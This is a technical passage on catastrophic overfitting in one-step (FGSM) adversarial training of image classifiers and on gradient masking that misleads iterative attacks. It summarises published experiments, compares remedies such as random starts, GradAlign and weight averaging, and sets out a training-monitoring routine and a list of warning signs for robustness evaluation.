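He, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, tested directly whether a network's prediction follows the label used in the attack. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with FGSM until accuracy under PGD collapsed. They then gave every image a random label, ran FGSM with that label, and counted how often the network predicted it. FGSM is meant to push the prediction away from the label it uses, so a normal network should predict the random label less than 10% of the time.

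The network trained at an epsilon of 16/255 gave the random label more than 90% of the time, and the one trained at 8/255 did so up to about 40% of the time. The changes almost completely determined the first network's answer. Label leaking could explain more than 40% of the second network's FGSM score, because the picture and the changes indicate the same class in an ordinary FGSM test but usually indicate different classes when the label is random.

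He et al. also removed the channel whose output varied most, out of 64 in the first layer of the collapsed network trained at 8/255. Accuracy under FGSM fell from 99.3% to 13.0%, while clean accuracy changed by 0.4 points. The same operation lowered FGSM accuracy by 2.6 points in a network that had not collapsed. The collapsed network's resistance to FGSM therefore depended almost entirely on a single channel.

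The two mechanisms can occur together. He and colleagues gradually lengthened the FGSM step on an example image. The collapsed network misclassified the image at short steps but predicted the label used in the attack at steps close to the full epsilon, so the loss must have risen and then fallen as the step grew.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, compare the effect to a backdoor, a hidden pattern that makes a network give a chosen answer. They argue that the changes FGSM makes to images when attacking a collapsed network contain a pattern for each class that many images share. When they penalised these patterns during training at an epsilon of 16/255, a ResNet-18 ended with 34.0% accuracy under ten-step PGD, against 0.0% without the penalty. This is indirect evidence, since other penalties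 also prevent collapse. The paper's plots also show the changes for different classes overlapping completely after collapse, so any class pattern must be a small part of them.

### Two ways to reach a low training loss

The second mechanism requires no information about the label. One-step training replaces the worst allowed image with the FGSM image, so the developer solves

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[L(\theta, x_{\text{FGSM}}, y)\big], \qquad x_{\text{FGSM}} = x+\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big).$$

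Tramèr and colleagues point out that a sufficiently flexible network can make this loss small in two very different ways. It can be robust, so that no allowed change produces a high loss:

$$L(\theta, x_{\text{FGSM}}, y)\;\approx\;\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\;\approx\;0.$$

Or it can have a loss so curved near the data that FGSM steps to a harmless image, although a harmful one exists:

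$$L(\theta, x_{\text{FGSM}}, y)\;\approx\;0\;\ll\;\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L(\theta,x+\delta,y).$$

They call this a degenerate solution. It satisfies the training objective as well as a robust solution does, because the objective does not include the maximum. The weights $\theta$ determine both the loss on the attacked image and the gradient that FGSM uses to produce that image. Training can therefore lower the loss either by making the network resist strong changes or by making FGSM produce weak ones.

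A single pixel again shows how this works. Suppose that epsilon is 1 and that changing the pixel by $u$ gives a loss of

$$L(u) = 0.1 + 0.1u + 1.9u^2 - 2.1u^3.$$

The clean image has a loss of 0.1 and a slope of 0.1. The slope is positive, so FGSM moves the pixel to $u=1$, where the loss is 0 and one-step training cannot lower it further. At $u=-1$, however, the loss is 4, so the network gives the correct class a probability of about 2%.

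I-FGSM from the original image would fail here too. It also starts by increasing $u$, then alternates around a low peak near $u=0.63$, where the loss is only 0.39. Starting from a random point between -1 and 1 would lead to the harmful image almost half the time, because the slope is negative everywhere below about -0.025. Real images have thousands of pixels, so there are many more directions for leaving such a region, but the example shows why a random start can matter.

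*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* gives direct evidence that the training loss barely differs between the two solutions. It compares two sets of weights from one run of FGSM training on CIFAR-10: the latest weights, which had lost their robustness, and a running average, which had kept it. Along a straight line from the average to the latest weights, with new attack images generated at each point, the training loss changed by at most 7.5%, while accuracy against ten-step PGD lost 69% to 77% of its value.

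### What training does to the gradient

Tramèr and colleagues looked for the degenerate solution in the one-step-trained ImageNet network of Kurakin and colleagues. They first compared the one-step attack's loss with that of a strong iterative attack, which they used as a substitute for the maximum possible loss because nobody can compute it. On 1,000 random images, the one-step attack achieved 19% of the iterative attack's loss against an undefended Inception v3 and 7% against the one-step-trained version. For Inception ResNet v2, the share fell from 17% to 8%. These shares may be too high, because the true maximum may exceed the loss the iterative attack found.

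They then compared the directions of the one-step and iterative changes by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The average fell from 0.13 on an undefended ImageNet network to 0.02 after one-step training, so the first gradient then gave almost no indication of where the iterative attack would end. The evidence is the drop in similarity, since even 0.13 means that FGSM and iterative attacks already differ considerably without the defense.

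The average size of the gradient grew from 0.10 to 0.17, so the loss near the images had become steeper, but it curved away before the one-step attack could use the slope. The larger gradient rules out a flat loss as the explanation, since a flat loss would have a small gradient whose direction might mean little.

As on CIFAR-10, the one-step-trained network was a poor source of attack images. One-step images from the undefended Inception v3 caused a 39.2% error rate on Inception v4, while those from the one-step-trained version caused 31.1%. The one-step-trained network misclassified 26.6% of the images made with its own gradients and 36.3% of those made with Inception v4's.

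Ensemble adversarial training, which takes some of its attack images from fixed networks, reduced the problem. It raised the one-step attack's share of the best known loss from 7% to 13% or 18%, depending on which fixed networks Tramèr and colleagues used. This supports the idea that the problem arises because the network influences the attack images it is trained on.

Tramèr and colleagues repeated the tests on MNIST at an epsilon of 0.3. During training, they computed FGSM with the network's predicted class instead of the true label, so label leaking cannot explain their results. The one-step attack's share of the best known loss still fell from 17% to 0% for convolutional network A and from 25% to 0% for convolutional network C.

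### A random step before the gradient

If the loss is misleading only close to the clean image, an attacker can move away from it before computing the gradient. Tramèr and colleagues' R+FGSM does this by changing every pixel by $\alpha$, up or down at random, and spending the rest of epsilon on an FGSM step:

$$x' = x+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(z), \qquad x^{\text{adv}} = x' + (\epsilon-\alpha)\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{x'} L(\theta,x',y)\big).$$

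Here $z$ is a list of random numbers from a normal distribution, and $\alpha$ is the size of the random step rather than the step size of I-FGSM. The two steps together change no pixel by more than epsilon, and the attack still computes only one gradient. With $\alpha=0.5$ in the one-pixel example, the random step goes to -0.5 half the time. The slope there is negative, so the second step reaches -1 and fools the network.

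The table shows the MNIST results as percentages. The first two numeric columns give the one-step attack's loss as a share of the best known loss, and the last two give the error rates of the networks trained with the one-step attack.

| Network | Share, undefended | Share, one-step-trained | FGSM error | R+FGSM error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, convolutional | 17 | 0 | 2.2 | 14.8 |
| B, convolutional with input dropout | 25 | 8 | 11.6 | 11.1 |
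| B without input dropout | 23 | 1 | 4.3 | 40.6 |
| C, convolutional | 25 | 0 | 3.7 | 17.1 |
| D, fully connected | 49 | 16 | 25.5 | 47.5 |

The random step raised the error rate from 2.2% to 14.8% for network A and from 4.3% to 40.6% for network B without input dropout. On the undefended versions of all five networks, it changed the error rate by at most five percentage points. A large increase in error from FGSM to R+FGSM is therefore a sign that the gradient at the clean image is misleading, and checking for it takes little compute.

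On ImageNet, with $\alpha$ set to half of $\epsilon$, adding a random step before the one-step attack raised the error rate of the one-step-trained Inception v3 from 26.6% to 64.8%. An iterative attack with two gradient steps reached only 58.3%, so a random first step was more effective against this network than one along the gradient. Against the one-step-trained Inception ResNet v2, the two-step attack was stronger, with an error rate of 41.6% compared with 37.5% for the randomised attack.

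Part of the improvement may come from the shorter gradient step rather than from the random one. In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) studied the corresponding question for training on CIFAR-10 at an epsilon of 8/255 and found that a random start helps mainly by making the total change smaller. Networks trained with plain FGSM steps of 7/255 kept 45.4% accuracy under PGD, compared with 45.6% for networks trained with a random start.

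R+FGSM cannot replace the iterative attack. Network C misclassified 17.1% of R+FGSM images but 29.3% of plain FGSM images made on an undefended network B, so even an attacker without access to C's gradients could cause more errors than R+FGSM does.

### Where one-step training does less damage

Network B is the only network in the table against which the random step did not help. During training, it used input dropout, which deletes a random fifth of the pixels each time the network processes an image. Tramèr and colleagues suggest that this varies the attack images enough to prevent the degenerate solution. Dropout in later layers had no such effect, and adding input dropout to networks A, C and D helped only marginally. Input dropout also slowed training, and others had found that it considerably lowers accuracy on ImageNet. R+FGSM is a weak test, so its failure against network B does not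 show that I-FGSM would fail too.

For an exactly linear network, FGSM would find the worst case, and no degenerate solution could exist. Network D, which has four fully connected layers, stayed close to linear, and this reduced the problem but did not remove it. After one-step training, FGSM still reached 16% of the best known loss on network D, more than on any other network in the table. But that share had fallen by two thirds, about as much as for network B, and the random step raised the error rate by 22 points.

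A small epsilon has a similar effect. Halving the step halves the change in loss predicted from the gradient, but cuts the error from curvature to about a quarter. FGSM therefore often finds nearly the same images as PGD at small epsilons, and Mądry and colleagues consider it a reasonable attack to train with in that range. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's experiments on CIFAR-10, plain FGSM training worked up to an epsilon of about 6/255. Even at 8/255, the average loss under PGD stayed within 5% of the loss under FGSM until the network suddenly lost its robustness.

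The reliability of FGSM as a test depends on the epsilon used in training as well as the one used in the test. Na and colleagues trained at epsilons of up to 16/255, and their network's gradients had already lost their direction within 3/255 of the clean image. FGSM is unreliable on such a network even at a small epsilon, as their I-FGSM results at 2/255 showed.

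## Checking for collapse during training

One-step training can go well for many epochs and then fail within a single epoch. Accuracy under PGD drops to almost zero, while accuracy under FGSM stays high or even rises. *Fast Is Better than Free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) named this failure catastrophic overfitting.

In a CIFAR-10 run by Andriushchenko and Flammarion at an epsilon of 8/255, the collapse came around epoch 23 of 30. Accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. A developer who tracked only FGSM accuracy would have mistaken this for an improvement. Clean accuracy doesn't reveal the collapse either. In a run that *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* examines, clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80% over 100 batches while accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%. The developer therefore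 has to run an iterative attack during training as well as at the end.

A check on training images can reveal catastrophic overfitting, because PGD accuracy falls to zero on those images as well as on new ones. In ordinary overfitting, by contrast, a network does well on its training images and badly on new ones.

### Small changes to the recipe

Wong and colleagues trained the same ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with several versions of one-step training at 8/255. They tested each version with 50 PGD steps of 2/255 and ten random restarts, and averaged the accuracies over three runs. The accuracies are in per cent.

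| Training | Clean | PGD | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the original image | 85.18 | 0.00 | 12.4 |
| The same, stopped early | 71.14 | 38.86 | 7.9 |
| FGSM from the previous batch's changes | 86.02 | 42.37 | 12.2 |
| FGSM from a random start, step 8/255 | 85.32 | 44.01 | 12.3 |
| FGSM from a random start, step 10/255 | 83.81 | 46.06 | 12.2 |
| FGSM from a random start, step 16/255 | 86.05 | 0.00 | 12.1 |
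| The same, stopped early | 70.93 | 40.38 | 8.8 |
| PGD, 7 steps | 82.46 | 50.69 | 68.8 |

A random start raised accuracy under PGD from zero to 44.01%, and a slightly larger step added two percentage points. The networks collapsed again with any step above 11/255. The clean accuracies of the collapsed networks looked normal.

As a remedy, Wong and colleagues ran five steps of PGD on one batch of 128 training images at the end of each epoch, and stopped training when accuracy suddenly dropped. This recovered robust accuracy of 38.86% for plain FGSM training and 40.38% for the 16/255 step. Clean accuracy was about 15 points lower because training ended before the network had finished learning.

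High accuracy under PGD could also come from a subtler form of gradient masking. Wong and colleagues ruled this out for small MNIST networks at an epsilon of 0.1. They trained the networks at 0.3 and used formal verification to compute exact robust accuracy at 0.1, which was 96.8% with random-start FGSM training and 96.7% with PGD training. Accuracy under PGD at 0.1 was 97.53% and 97.66%, so it overstated robustness by less than one percentage point. Verification required too much computation to repeat at 0.3, where accuracy under PGD was 88.77% and 89.90%.

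The result of one-step training on MNIST can also vary with the random seed. Across ten seeds, networks trained with the older R+FGSM method (a small random step followed by a half-length FGSM step) averaged 34.6% accuracy under attack, with a standard deviation of 36 points, so one successful run was weak evidence that the next would succeed. When Wong and colleagues drew the starting point from the whole allowed range and took a full step, the average rose to 86.2% and the standard deviation fell to 0.75 points.

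### Why a random start helps

Wong and colleagues proposed that a random start makes the training images more varied. Plain FGSM changes every pixel by exactly epsilon, so the network is never trained on smaller changes and may be robust only at the edge of the allowed range. When they attacked a collapsed network with PGD, the successful changes tended to lie further inside the range.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this idea by training networks with ten-step PGD and extending every pixel change to plus or minus epsilon. The networks kept 50.64% accuracy under PGD without training on intermediate changes, compared with 50.48% after ordinary PGD training. Intermediate changes are therefore not necessary, provided that the training attack finds a damaging combination of full-size changes.

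Their own explanation is the one mentioned earlier, that a random start makes the total change smaller. A short calculation shows by how much. Suppose a pixel starts at a random point between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$, moves by $\alpha$ and is then clipped. Whichever way it moves, the average squared change is

$$\mathbb{E}[\delta_i^2] = \frac{\epsilon^2}{3} + \frac{\alpha^2}{2} - \frac{\alpha^3}{6\epsilon}.$$

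For a step of $\epsilon$, the square root of this is $0.82\,\epsilon$, or about 6.5/255 when $\epsilon = 8/255$. It rises to 7.1/255 for a step of $1.25\,\epsilon$ and to 8/255 for a step of $2\epsilon$, which carries every pixel to the edge wherever it started. Plain FGSM also changes each pixel by 8/255, so the two recipes in the table that collapsed are the two with the longest changes. This fits the earlier finding that plain FGSM steps of 7/255 work about as well in training as a random start.

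Length is only part of the explanation. With a step of $1.25\,\epsilon$, random-start training avoided collapse up to an epsilon of 9/255, where the typical change is 8/255, while plain FGSM training worked only up to about 6/255. So either the random start has another benefit, or the size of the allowed range itself matters. On ImageNet at 6/255, the order was reversed. Random-start training collapsed after about three epochs and ended at 0.1% accuracy under PGD, while plain FGSM training kept 20.6%. Each method was run only once, and Andriushchenko and Flammarion treat the reversal as an open question.

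At larger epsilons, the random start stops helping on CIFAR-10 as well. With the step size Wong and colleagues recommend, accuracy under PGD was 0% at an epsilon of 10/255. Early stopping brought accuracy back up to 22.24% at 16/255, compared with 30.65% for ten-step PGD training.

### Keeping the gradient steady

FGSM finds the worst allowed change if the gradient is the same throughout the allowed range. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured how close a network comes to this using gradient alignment, the average cosine similarity between the gradient at an image $x$ and the gradient at a random nearby point $x+\eta$. In the run that collapsed around epoch 23, gradient alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch.

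Newly initialised networks have high gradient alignment, about 0.85 for a ResNet-18, which explains why one-step training works at first. A network with a single layer of four filters also collapsed, at an epsilon of 10/255, so depth is not the cause of the later collapse. One of its filters had become an edge detector that strongly amplifies small noise. Setting that filter to zero raised the alignment from 0.08 to 0.71.

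Their remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty to the training loss for each image:

$$1-\cos\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y),\,\nabla_x L(\theta,x+\eta,y)\big).$$

The penalty depends only on the direction of the gradients, so the network cannot reduce it just by making them smaller. The table shows percentage accuracy on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images under 50 PGD steps with ten restarts. Each figure is an average of five runs without early stopping.

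| Training | Epsilon 8/255 | Epsilon 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| FGSM from a random start | 45.10 | 0.00 |
| Free | 45.90 | 0.00 |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 47.58 | 28.88 |
| PGD, 2 steps | 48.43 | 9.92 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 50.04 | 33.24 |

At 16/255, GradAlign was the only one-step method that did not collapse, but it took about three times as long as plain FGSM training. Two-step PGD training averaged 9.92% with a standard deviation of 14 points, so some runs failed and others did not. Developers who train with a few PGD steps at a large epsilon therefore need to check for collapse too.

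### Recovery within a few batches

In *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training*, Li, Jana and colleagues (2020) compared two CIFAR-10 runs of random-start training, one that ended well and one that collapsed around epoch 26. They measured the successful run's robustness every ten batches over the last five epochs and found that it also dropped suddenly, but recovered almost at once. They concluded that a random start helps by letting training recover from collapse, not by preventing it.

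Recovery becomes less reliable in longer training. Li and colleagues started 25 runs, each planned for 100 epochs with a learning rate that falls in steps, and a collapse ended every run by epoch 70.

To test the idea, they trained with FGSM without the random start. Whenever accuracy under PGD dropped on held-out images, they trained on PGD images for a few batches. The network collapsed repeatedly, recovered each time and finished robust. Restoring the random start made the collapses much rarer, so it helps prevent collapse as well as helping the network recover.

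Their full method keeps the random start and tests the model on a random validation batch every 20 training batches. If accuracy has fallen by more than ten points since the previous test, the next 20 batches use ten-step PGD. On CIFAR-10, this method reached 48.43% accuracy under PGD after 28 minutes of training. The standard 30-epoch recipe reached 46.14% in 12 minutes, and PGD training reached 51.74% in 166 minutes. Switching to PGD for the last few epochs raised the method's accuracy to 53.09%, with a total training time of 41 minutes.

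A network that recovers from collapse by training on PGD images might resist only PGD attacks. To test this, Li and colleagues attacked a network immediately after recovery with two other iterative methods. Its accuracy stayed between 38% and 42% under every attack.

### Drifting weights

*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* tracks the collapse in even finer detail. In one plain FGSM run at 8/255, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% within a single epoch. Checkpoints every 25 batches showed that the fall took about 75 batches, or a fifth of an epoch.

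The cosine similarity between the one-step change and the PGD change declined from 0.79 to 0.32 over the 200 to 300 batches before the collapse. A developer who measures it once per epoch will usually miss this warning. The gap between FGSM and PGD accuracy is not a dependable warning, since healthy runs also had gaps of 15 points.

The paper argues that training does nothing to bring the weights back as they drift, because the one-step training loss barely changes. A running average of the weights kept 44% to 46% accuracy throughout the event, partly because each batch replaces only 0.05% of the average, so 75 batches replace less than 4% of it. But this lag alone would delay the average's collapse by a few epochs at most. Pan and Yao's benchmark includes 11 CIFAR-10 runs that collapsed. The average collapsed 6 to 24 epochs later in four of them and not at all in the other seven.

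The proposed safeguard replaces the weights with their running average when validation accuracy under ten-step PGD falls more than eight points below its best. In healthy runs, accuracy never fell more than 6.5 points below its best, and in every observed collapse the first bad epoch was at least 9.6 points below. On one seed, an eight-point threshold led to a final accuracy of 50.61% under AutoAttack. A ten-point threshold triggered the replacement one epoch later, when the averaged weights had also deteriorated, and the run ended at 7.94%.

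The safeguard works only if the average stays robust. It worked with a training method designed to keep the average robust, but with plain FGSM training the average also drifted, and the result was 38.34%. The evidence for complete protection is also limited, because four runs without a collapse are compatible with a true collapse rate as high as 53%.

### Hidden patterns and unusual weights

Zhao and colleagues, who worked mainly at 16/255 with random-start training, compare collapse to a backdoor and borrowed a remedy from backdoor research. They trained a collapsed network on clean images for one epoch, then resumed one-step training. Final accuracy under 50 PGD steps was 21.75%, compared with 0.00% without the repair. Training on clean images does not make a network robust, so the repair probably works by moving the weights out of the collapsed state, which lets FGSM find damaging changes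 again. Zhao and colleagues warn that collapse tends to return.

They also found that collapsed networks contain weights far from the average for their layer. A penalty on such weights kept all three of their runs stable and gave 22.70% accuracy under the same attack. Ordinary weight decay, which penalises all large weights, did not prevent collapse.

The studies agree that the one-step attack stops finding damaging changes that still exist, and that a developer can reverse the collapse with PGD images, clean images or averaged weights. They disagree about whether one-step training can reverse it unaided. The random-start run of Li and colleagues did recover, but according to the weight-drift account, the training loss exerts almost no pull back towards robustness. The two findings may be compatible, because the drift measurements come from plain FGSM training, and a random start changes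 which images enter the loss.

Researchers also disagree about where in the network the damage lies. When He and colleagues removed one channel from a collapsed network, it lost its resistance to FGSM, and Zhao and colleagues attribute the damage to a minority of extreme weights. The weight-drift study restored the most altered layers, which held the top fifth of the change, to their earlier values, but accuracy under PGD rose only from 4.3% to 13.3%, compared with 40.9% before the collapse. These tests measured different things, so it may be that a few channels are enough to defeat FGSM while the loss of real robustness is spread across the network.

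The results for GradAlign conflict. At 16/255, all three GradAlign runs by Zhao and colleagues collapsed to 0.00%, while the five runs by Andriushchenko and Flammarion averaged 28.88%. Andriushchenko and Flammarion also saw collapses when they gave the penalty too little weight, so different settings may explain the conflict. A developer who adopts GradAlign should still check every run.

### What the benchmark's selection rule misses

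Pan and Yao keep the version of each network that is most accurate under ten-step PGD on held-out images. The table gives more of their CIFAR-10 results at 8/255, mostly for methods that try to prevent collapse. N-FGSM draws its random start from a range wider than epsilon, and ELLE penalises nonlinearity in the loss. Accuracies are percentages averaged over three runs, with standard deviations in percentage points.

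| Training | Clean | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 50 steps | AutoAttack | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 69.2 ± 1.0 | 43.0 ± 0.3 | 42.5 ± 0.3 | 37.3 ± 0.3 | 33 |
| FGSM from a random start | 77.7 ± 4.7 | 49.2 ± 5.1 | 48.3 ± 5.3 | 43.1 ± 5.3 | 32 |
| N-FGSM | 78.6 ± 2.3 | 53.6 ± 0.3 | 53.1 ± 0.3 | 47.8 ± 0.4 | 32 |
| GradAlign | 79.4 ± 2.0 | 53.6 ± 0.4 | 52.9 ± 0.3 | 48.0 ± 0.6 | 94 |
| ELLE | 77.8 ± 8.8 | 50.7 ± 3.5 | 47.2 ± 8.8 | 32.5 ± 25.3 | 49 |
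| PGD with averaged weights | 82.4 ± 0.3 | 55.1 ± 0.3 | 54.2 ± 0.2 | 50.5 ± 0.2 | 117 |

Plain FGSM training's low clean accuracy, 69.2%, suggests that the rule selected model checkpoints from early in training, as early stopping would. N-FGSM nearly matched GradAlign in a third of the time.

The rule can fail, as it seems to have in ELLE, where the ten-step check selected a network with almost no robustness. If two of the three runs were alike, the averages and standard deviations imply that the third scored about 47% under ten PGD steps, 37% under 50 and only 3% under AutoAttack.

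The weight-drift study describes a similar case in a run without the safeguard. The network's accuracy on validation images under ten-step PGD stayed at 59.2% until the end of training, but its accuracy on test images was only 25.6% under 50-step PGD and less than 8% under AutoAttack. The paper concludes that the network had memorised the validation distribution. But the validation attack was also weaker because it used fewer steps, which may explain part of the difference.

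### A monitoring procedure

These results support the following routine for CIFAR-10 at an epsilon of 8/255. On MNIST, the developer should use the same routine with a step size suited to an epsilon of 0.3.

1. Before training, set aside 1,000 training images and never train on them. At an accuracy of 45%, the margin of error is then about three points. It is almost nine points for a single batch of 128, too wide to detect an eight-point drop reliably. Using the test set for this purpose would bias the final result.

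2. After every epoch, attack these images with ten PGD steps of 2/255 from a random start, using the same random seed each time. Record accuracy on clean images and under FGSM as well. The PGD check takes about 10,000 gradients, roughly a tenth of an epoch of one-step training. Fewer steps can mislead: in the weight-drift study, a three-step attack reported accuracy rising to 86% while ten steps broke the network.

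3. Compute the attack in single precision, even if training uses half precision for speed. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that rounding errors in half-precision gradients can make a network look more robust than it is.

4. Save the weights at every check. Treat a fall of more than eight points below the best PGD accuracy so far as a probable collapse, especially if FGSM accuracy rises at the same time. The eight-point figure comes from one training method, so a developer using another should first see how much accuracy varies in healthy runs.

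5. After a collapse, either stop and return to the best saved weights, or go back to them and continue with PGD images for a while. A developer who wants to repair the network without going back should check every 20 batches, as Li and colleagues did, because an entire collapse fits between two checks made an epoch apart. If the collapse came early, it is usually better to start again with a shorter step or with GradAlign than to accept a half-trained network.

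6. At the end, take the three or four saved versions with the highest PGD accuracy and attack each on the held-out images with 50 steps and ten restarts. Discard any version whose accuracy falls far more than the others', or whose clean accuracy is suspiciously high for its training method. Keep the one with the highest accuracy under the longer attack, and use the test set only for that version.

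A developer who also saves a running average of the weights can include the averaged model in the same comparison. The developer may first have to use training images to recompute the model's batch-normalisation statistics, the stored averages the network uses to rescale its internal values. In the weight-drift study, averaged weights with outdated statistics scored no better than chance, which a developer could easily mistake for a collapse.

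## Signs that the iterative attack has failed

I-FGSM can also make a model look more robust than it is. The attack follows the gradient at every step, so it fails if the gradient is zero, random or misleading, even when there are changes to the input that would cause a misclassification. Robustness is also overestimated when the steps add up to too little distance or when one-step adversarial training masks the gradient, but the failures below can occur with sound settings and other defences too.

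### A gradient of exactly zero

If the gradient at the original image is zero, I-FGSM never changes the image, so accuracy under attack equals clean accuracy. This happens with the rounding step on MNIST.

Preprocessing often causes the attack to fail. Thermometer encoding, a defence from 2018, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros that shows which thresholds the value exceeds. With ten levels, a pixel value of 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. A small change to the pixel usually crosses no threshold, so the gradient is zero. Its developers trained a CIFAR-10 network with this encoding and reported 80% accuracy at an epsilon of 0.031 under an iterative attack they had designed for it.

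In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) kept the encoding when computing the prediction but replaced it with a smooth ramp when computing the gradient. Accuracy fell to 30%, below the 47% they measured for the PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues, which has no encoding.

A very confident model can also produce a zero gradient. Let $z_i$ be the model's score for class $i$, known as a logit, and $p_i$ the probability it computes from the scores. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

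$$\nabla_x L = -(1-p_y)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i\ne y} p_i\,\nabla_x z_i .$$

As $p_y$ approaches 1, every factor in front of a gradient approaches 0. Taking the sign still works when the gradient is tiny, but not when the computer has rounded it to zero. According to *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (2025), $e^{-\lambda}$ rounds to zero once $\lambda$ exceeds about 16.6 in half precision, 103 in single precision and 744 in double precision. In half precision, a correct logit 17 points above all the others therefore stops the attack.

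Croce and Hein showed this failure on a defended CIFAR-10 model in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*. The gradient was zero for almost every pixel value, and 100 steps of PGD had little effect. When they divided all the logits by a positive constant, PGD found many more errors. This does not change which class has the highest score, so the original model also misclassifies every example found this way.

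### A poor local maximum

The attack can also get stuck at a local maximum of the loss where the model still classifies the image correctly. The loss then levels off without a misclassification, and different random starts often end at very different losses.

The logit pairing defence shows how large the resulting overestimate can be. In *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) proposed training penalties on the logits. Clean logit pairing (CLP) penalises differences between the logits of two clean images, and logit squeezing (LSQ) penalises large logits. Neither requires adversarial images, and Kannan and colleagues reported that CLP was competitive with adversarial training on two datasets. Adversarial logit pairing (ALP) penalises differences between the logits of each clean image and its attacked version.

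In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) trained their own versions of these models and attacked 1,000 test images from each dataset. The short attack took 40 steps of 0.01 on MNIST and 10 steps of 2/255 on CIFAR-10. The long attack took 200 steps of about 0.2 on MNIST and 400 steps of 4/255 on CIFAR-10. The table shows percentage accuracy.

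| Dataset and epsilon | Training | Short attack | Long attack, one start | Long attack, many starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | CLP | 62.4 | 29.1 | 4.1 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | LSQ | 70.6 | 39.0 | 5.0 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | ALP | 96.0 | 93.8 | 88.9 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | PGD | 95.2 | 92.7 | 88.0 |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | CLP | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | LSQ | 27.0 | 7.0 | 1.7 |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | ALP | 23.6 | 11.7 | 10.7 |
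| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | PGD | 16.0 | 7.6 | 6.7 |

"Many starts" means 10,000 on MNIST, which takes up to two million gradients per image, and 100 on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, LSQ looked much better than PGD training under the short attack, but PGD training did better under the long attack with many starts.

Accuracy may have dropped from the short attack to the long one partly because the long attack's steps could move a pixel farther. The steps of the short attacks added up to only about 1.3 times epsilon per pixel. This difference cannot explain the further drop when the number of starts rose from one to 10,000. On MNIST, the extra starts lowered accuracy by 25 percentage points for CLP and 34 for LSQ, but by less than five for PGD training.

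Mosbach and colleagues also plotted the loss that each of the 10,000 starts reached on individual MNIST images. On some images, only a few starts reached a loss above 2.3, the natural logarithm of 10. A loss above that value means the model misclassifies the image, because the correct digit has a probability below 0.1 and another digit must be more likely.

ALP kept most of its accuracy on MNIST. Mosbach and colleagues leave open whether its small lead over adversarial training is real or comes from a distorted loss surface.

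### Randomness in the model

Some defences add noise or switch off parts of the network at random for each prediction. The gradient then differs each time it is computed, and a single gradient may point in a useless direction. Stochastic activation pruning, which randomly sets some of a network's internal values to zero, looked robust on CIFAR-10 when its developers attacked it with a single gradient step. Athalye and colleagues averaged ten gradients at each step of an iterative attack and reduced the defence's accuracy to 0% at an epsilon of 0.031.

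Pintor and colleagues measure this instability by drawing 100 points within a distance of 0.001 of an image and computing the loss at each. If the loss differs from its value at the image by 10% or more on average, they consider the gradient unreliable. This check also detects deterministic models with very noisy gradients.

They recommend checking for zero and unstable gradients on a few images before running the full attack, because either problem would make the full run useless. After the attack, the tester should check whether the highest loss so far is still rising. They consider an attack unfinished if the last ten steps account for 1% or more of the total increase in this loss.

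| Failure | What the tester sees | What to try first |
|---|---|---|
| Flat preprocessing | The attack returns its starting image | Use a smooth replacement when computing the gradient |
| Saturated loss | The loss is almost 0 and most gradient entries are exactly 0 | Divide the logits by a constant |
| Poor local maximum | The loss levels off while the model is still right, and restarts end at different losses | Use larger steps and many more restarts |
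| Random model | Loss and gradient change when the tester repeats the computation | Average the gradient over several runs |
| Attack skips part of the defence | Images fool the simplified model but not the full one | Include every component in the attack |

The last row applies when a tester removes an awkward component, such as JPEG compression, and attacks what remains.

### The five signs

A tester may not know which part of a model is interfering with the attack. Athalye and colleagues studied nine defences from ICLR 2018 whose developers claimed white-box robustness, and found that seven depended on gradients that were unusable by design. They broke six of those completely and one partially. They also list five kinds of result that suggest a gradient problem. Each contradicts something that should be true of a well-run attack.

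**One-step attacks beat iterative ones.** An iterative attacker could also take just one step, so being able to take more should never be a disadvantage. If FGSM causes more errors, the iterative attack is probably stuck at a local maximum. Carlini and colleagues suggest plotting the loss at each step for a single image. The loss should mostly rise, and if it doesn't, a smaller step may help.

**Black-box attacks beat white-box ones.** A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, so if the white-box attack reduces accuracy less, that is evidence that it is failing. In the developers' published tests of thermometer encoding, images made on an ordinary adversarially trained model reduced accuracy to 67%, while their white-box attack left it at 80%.

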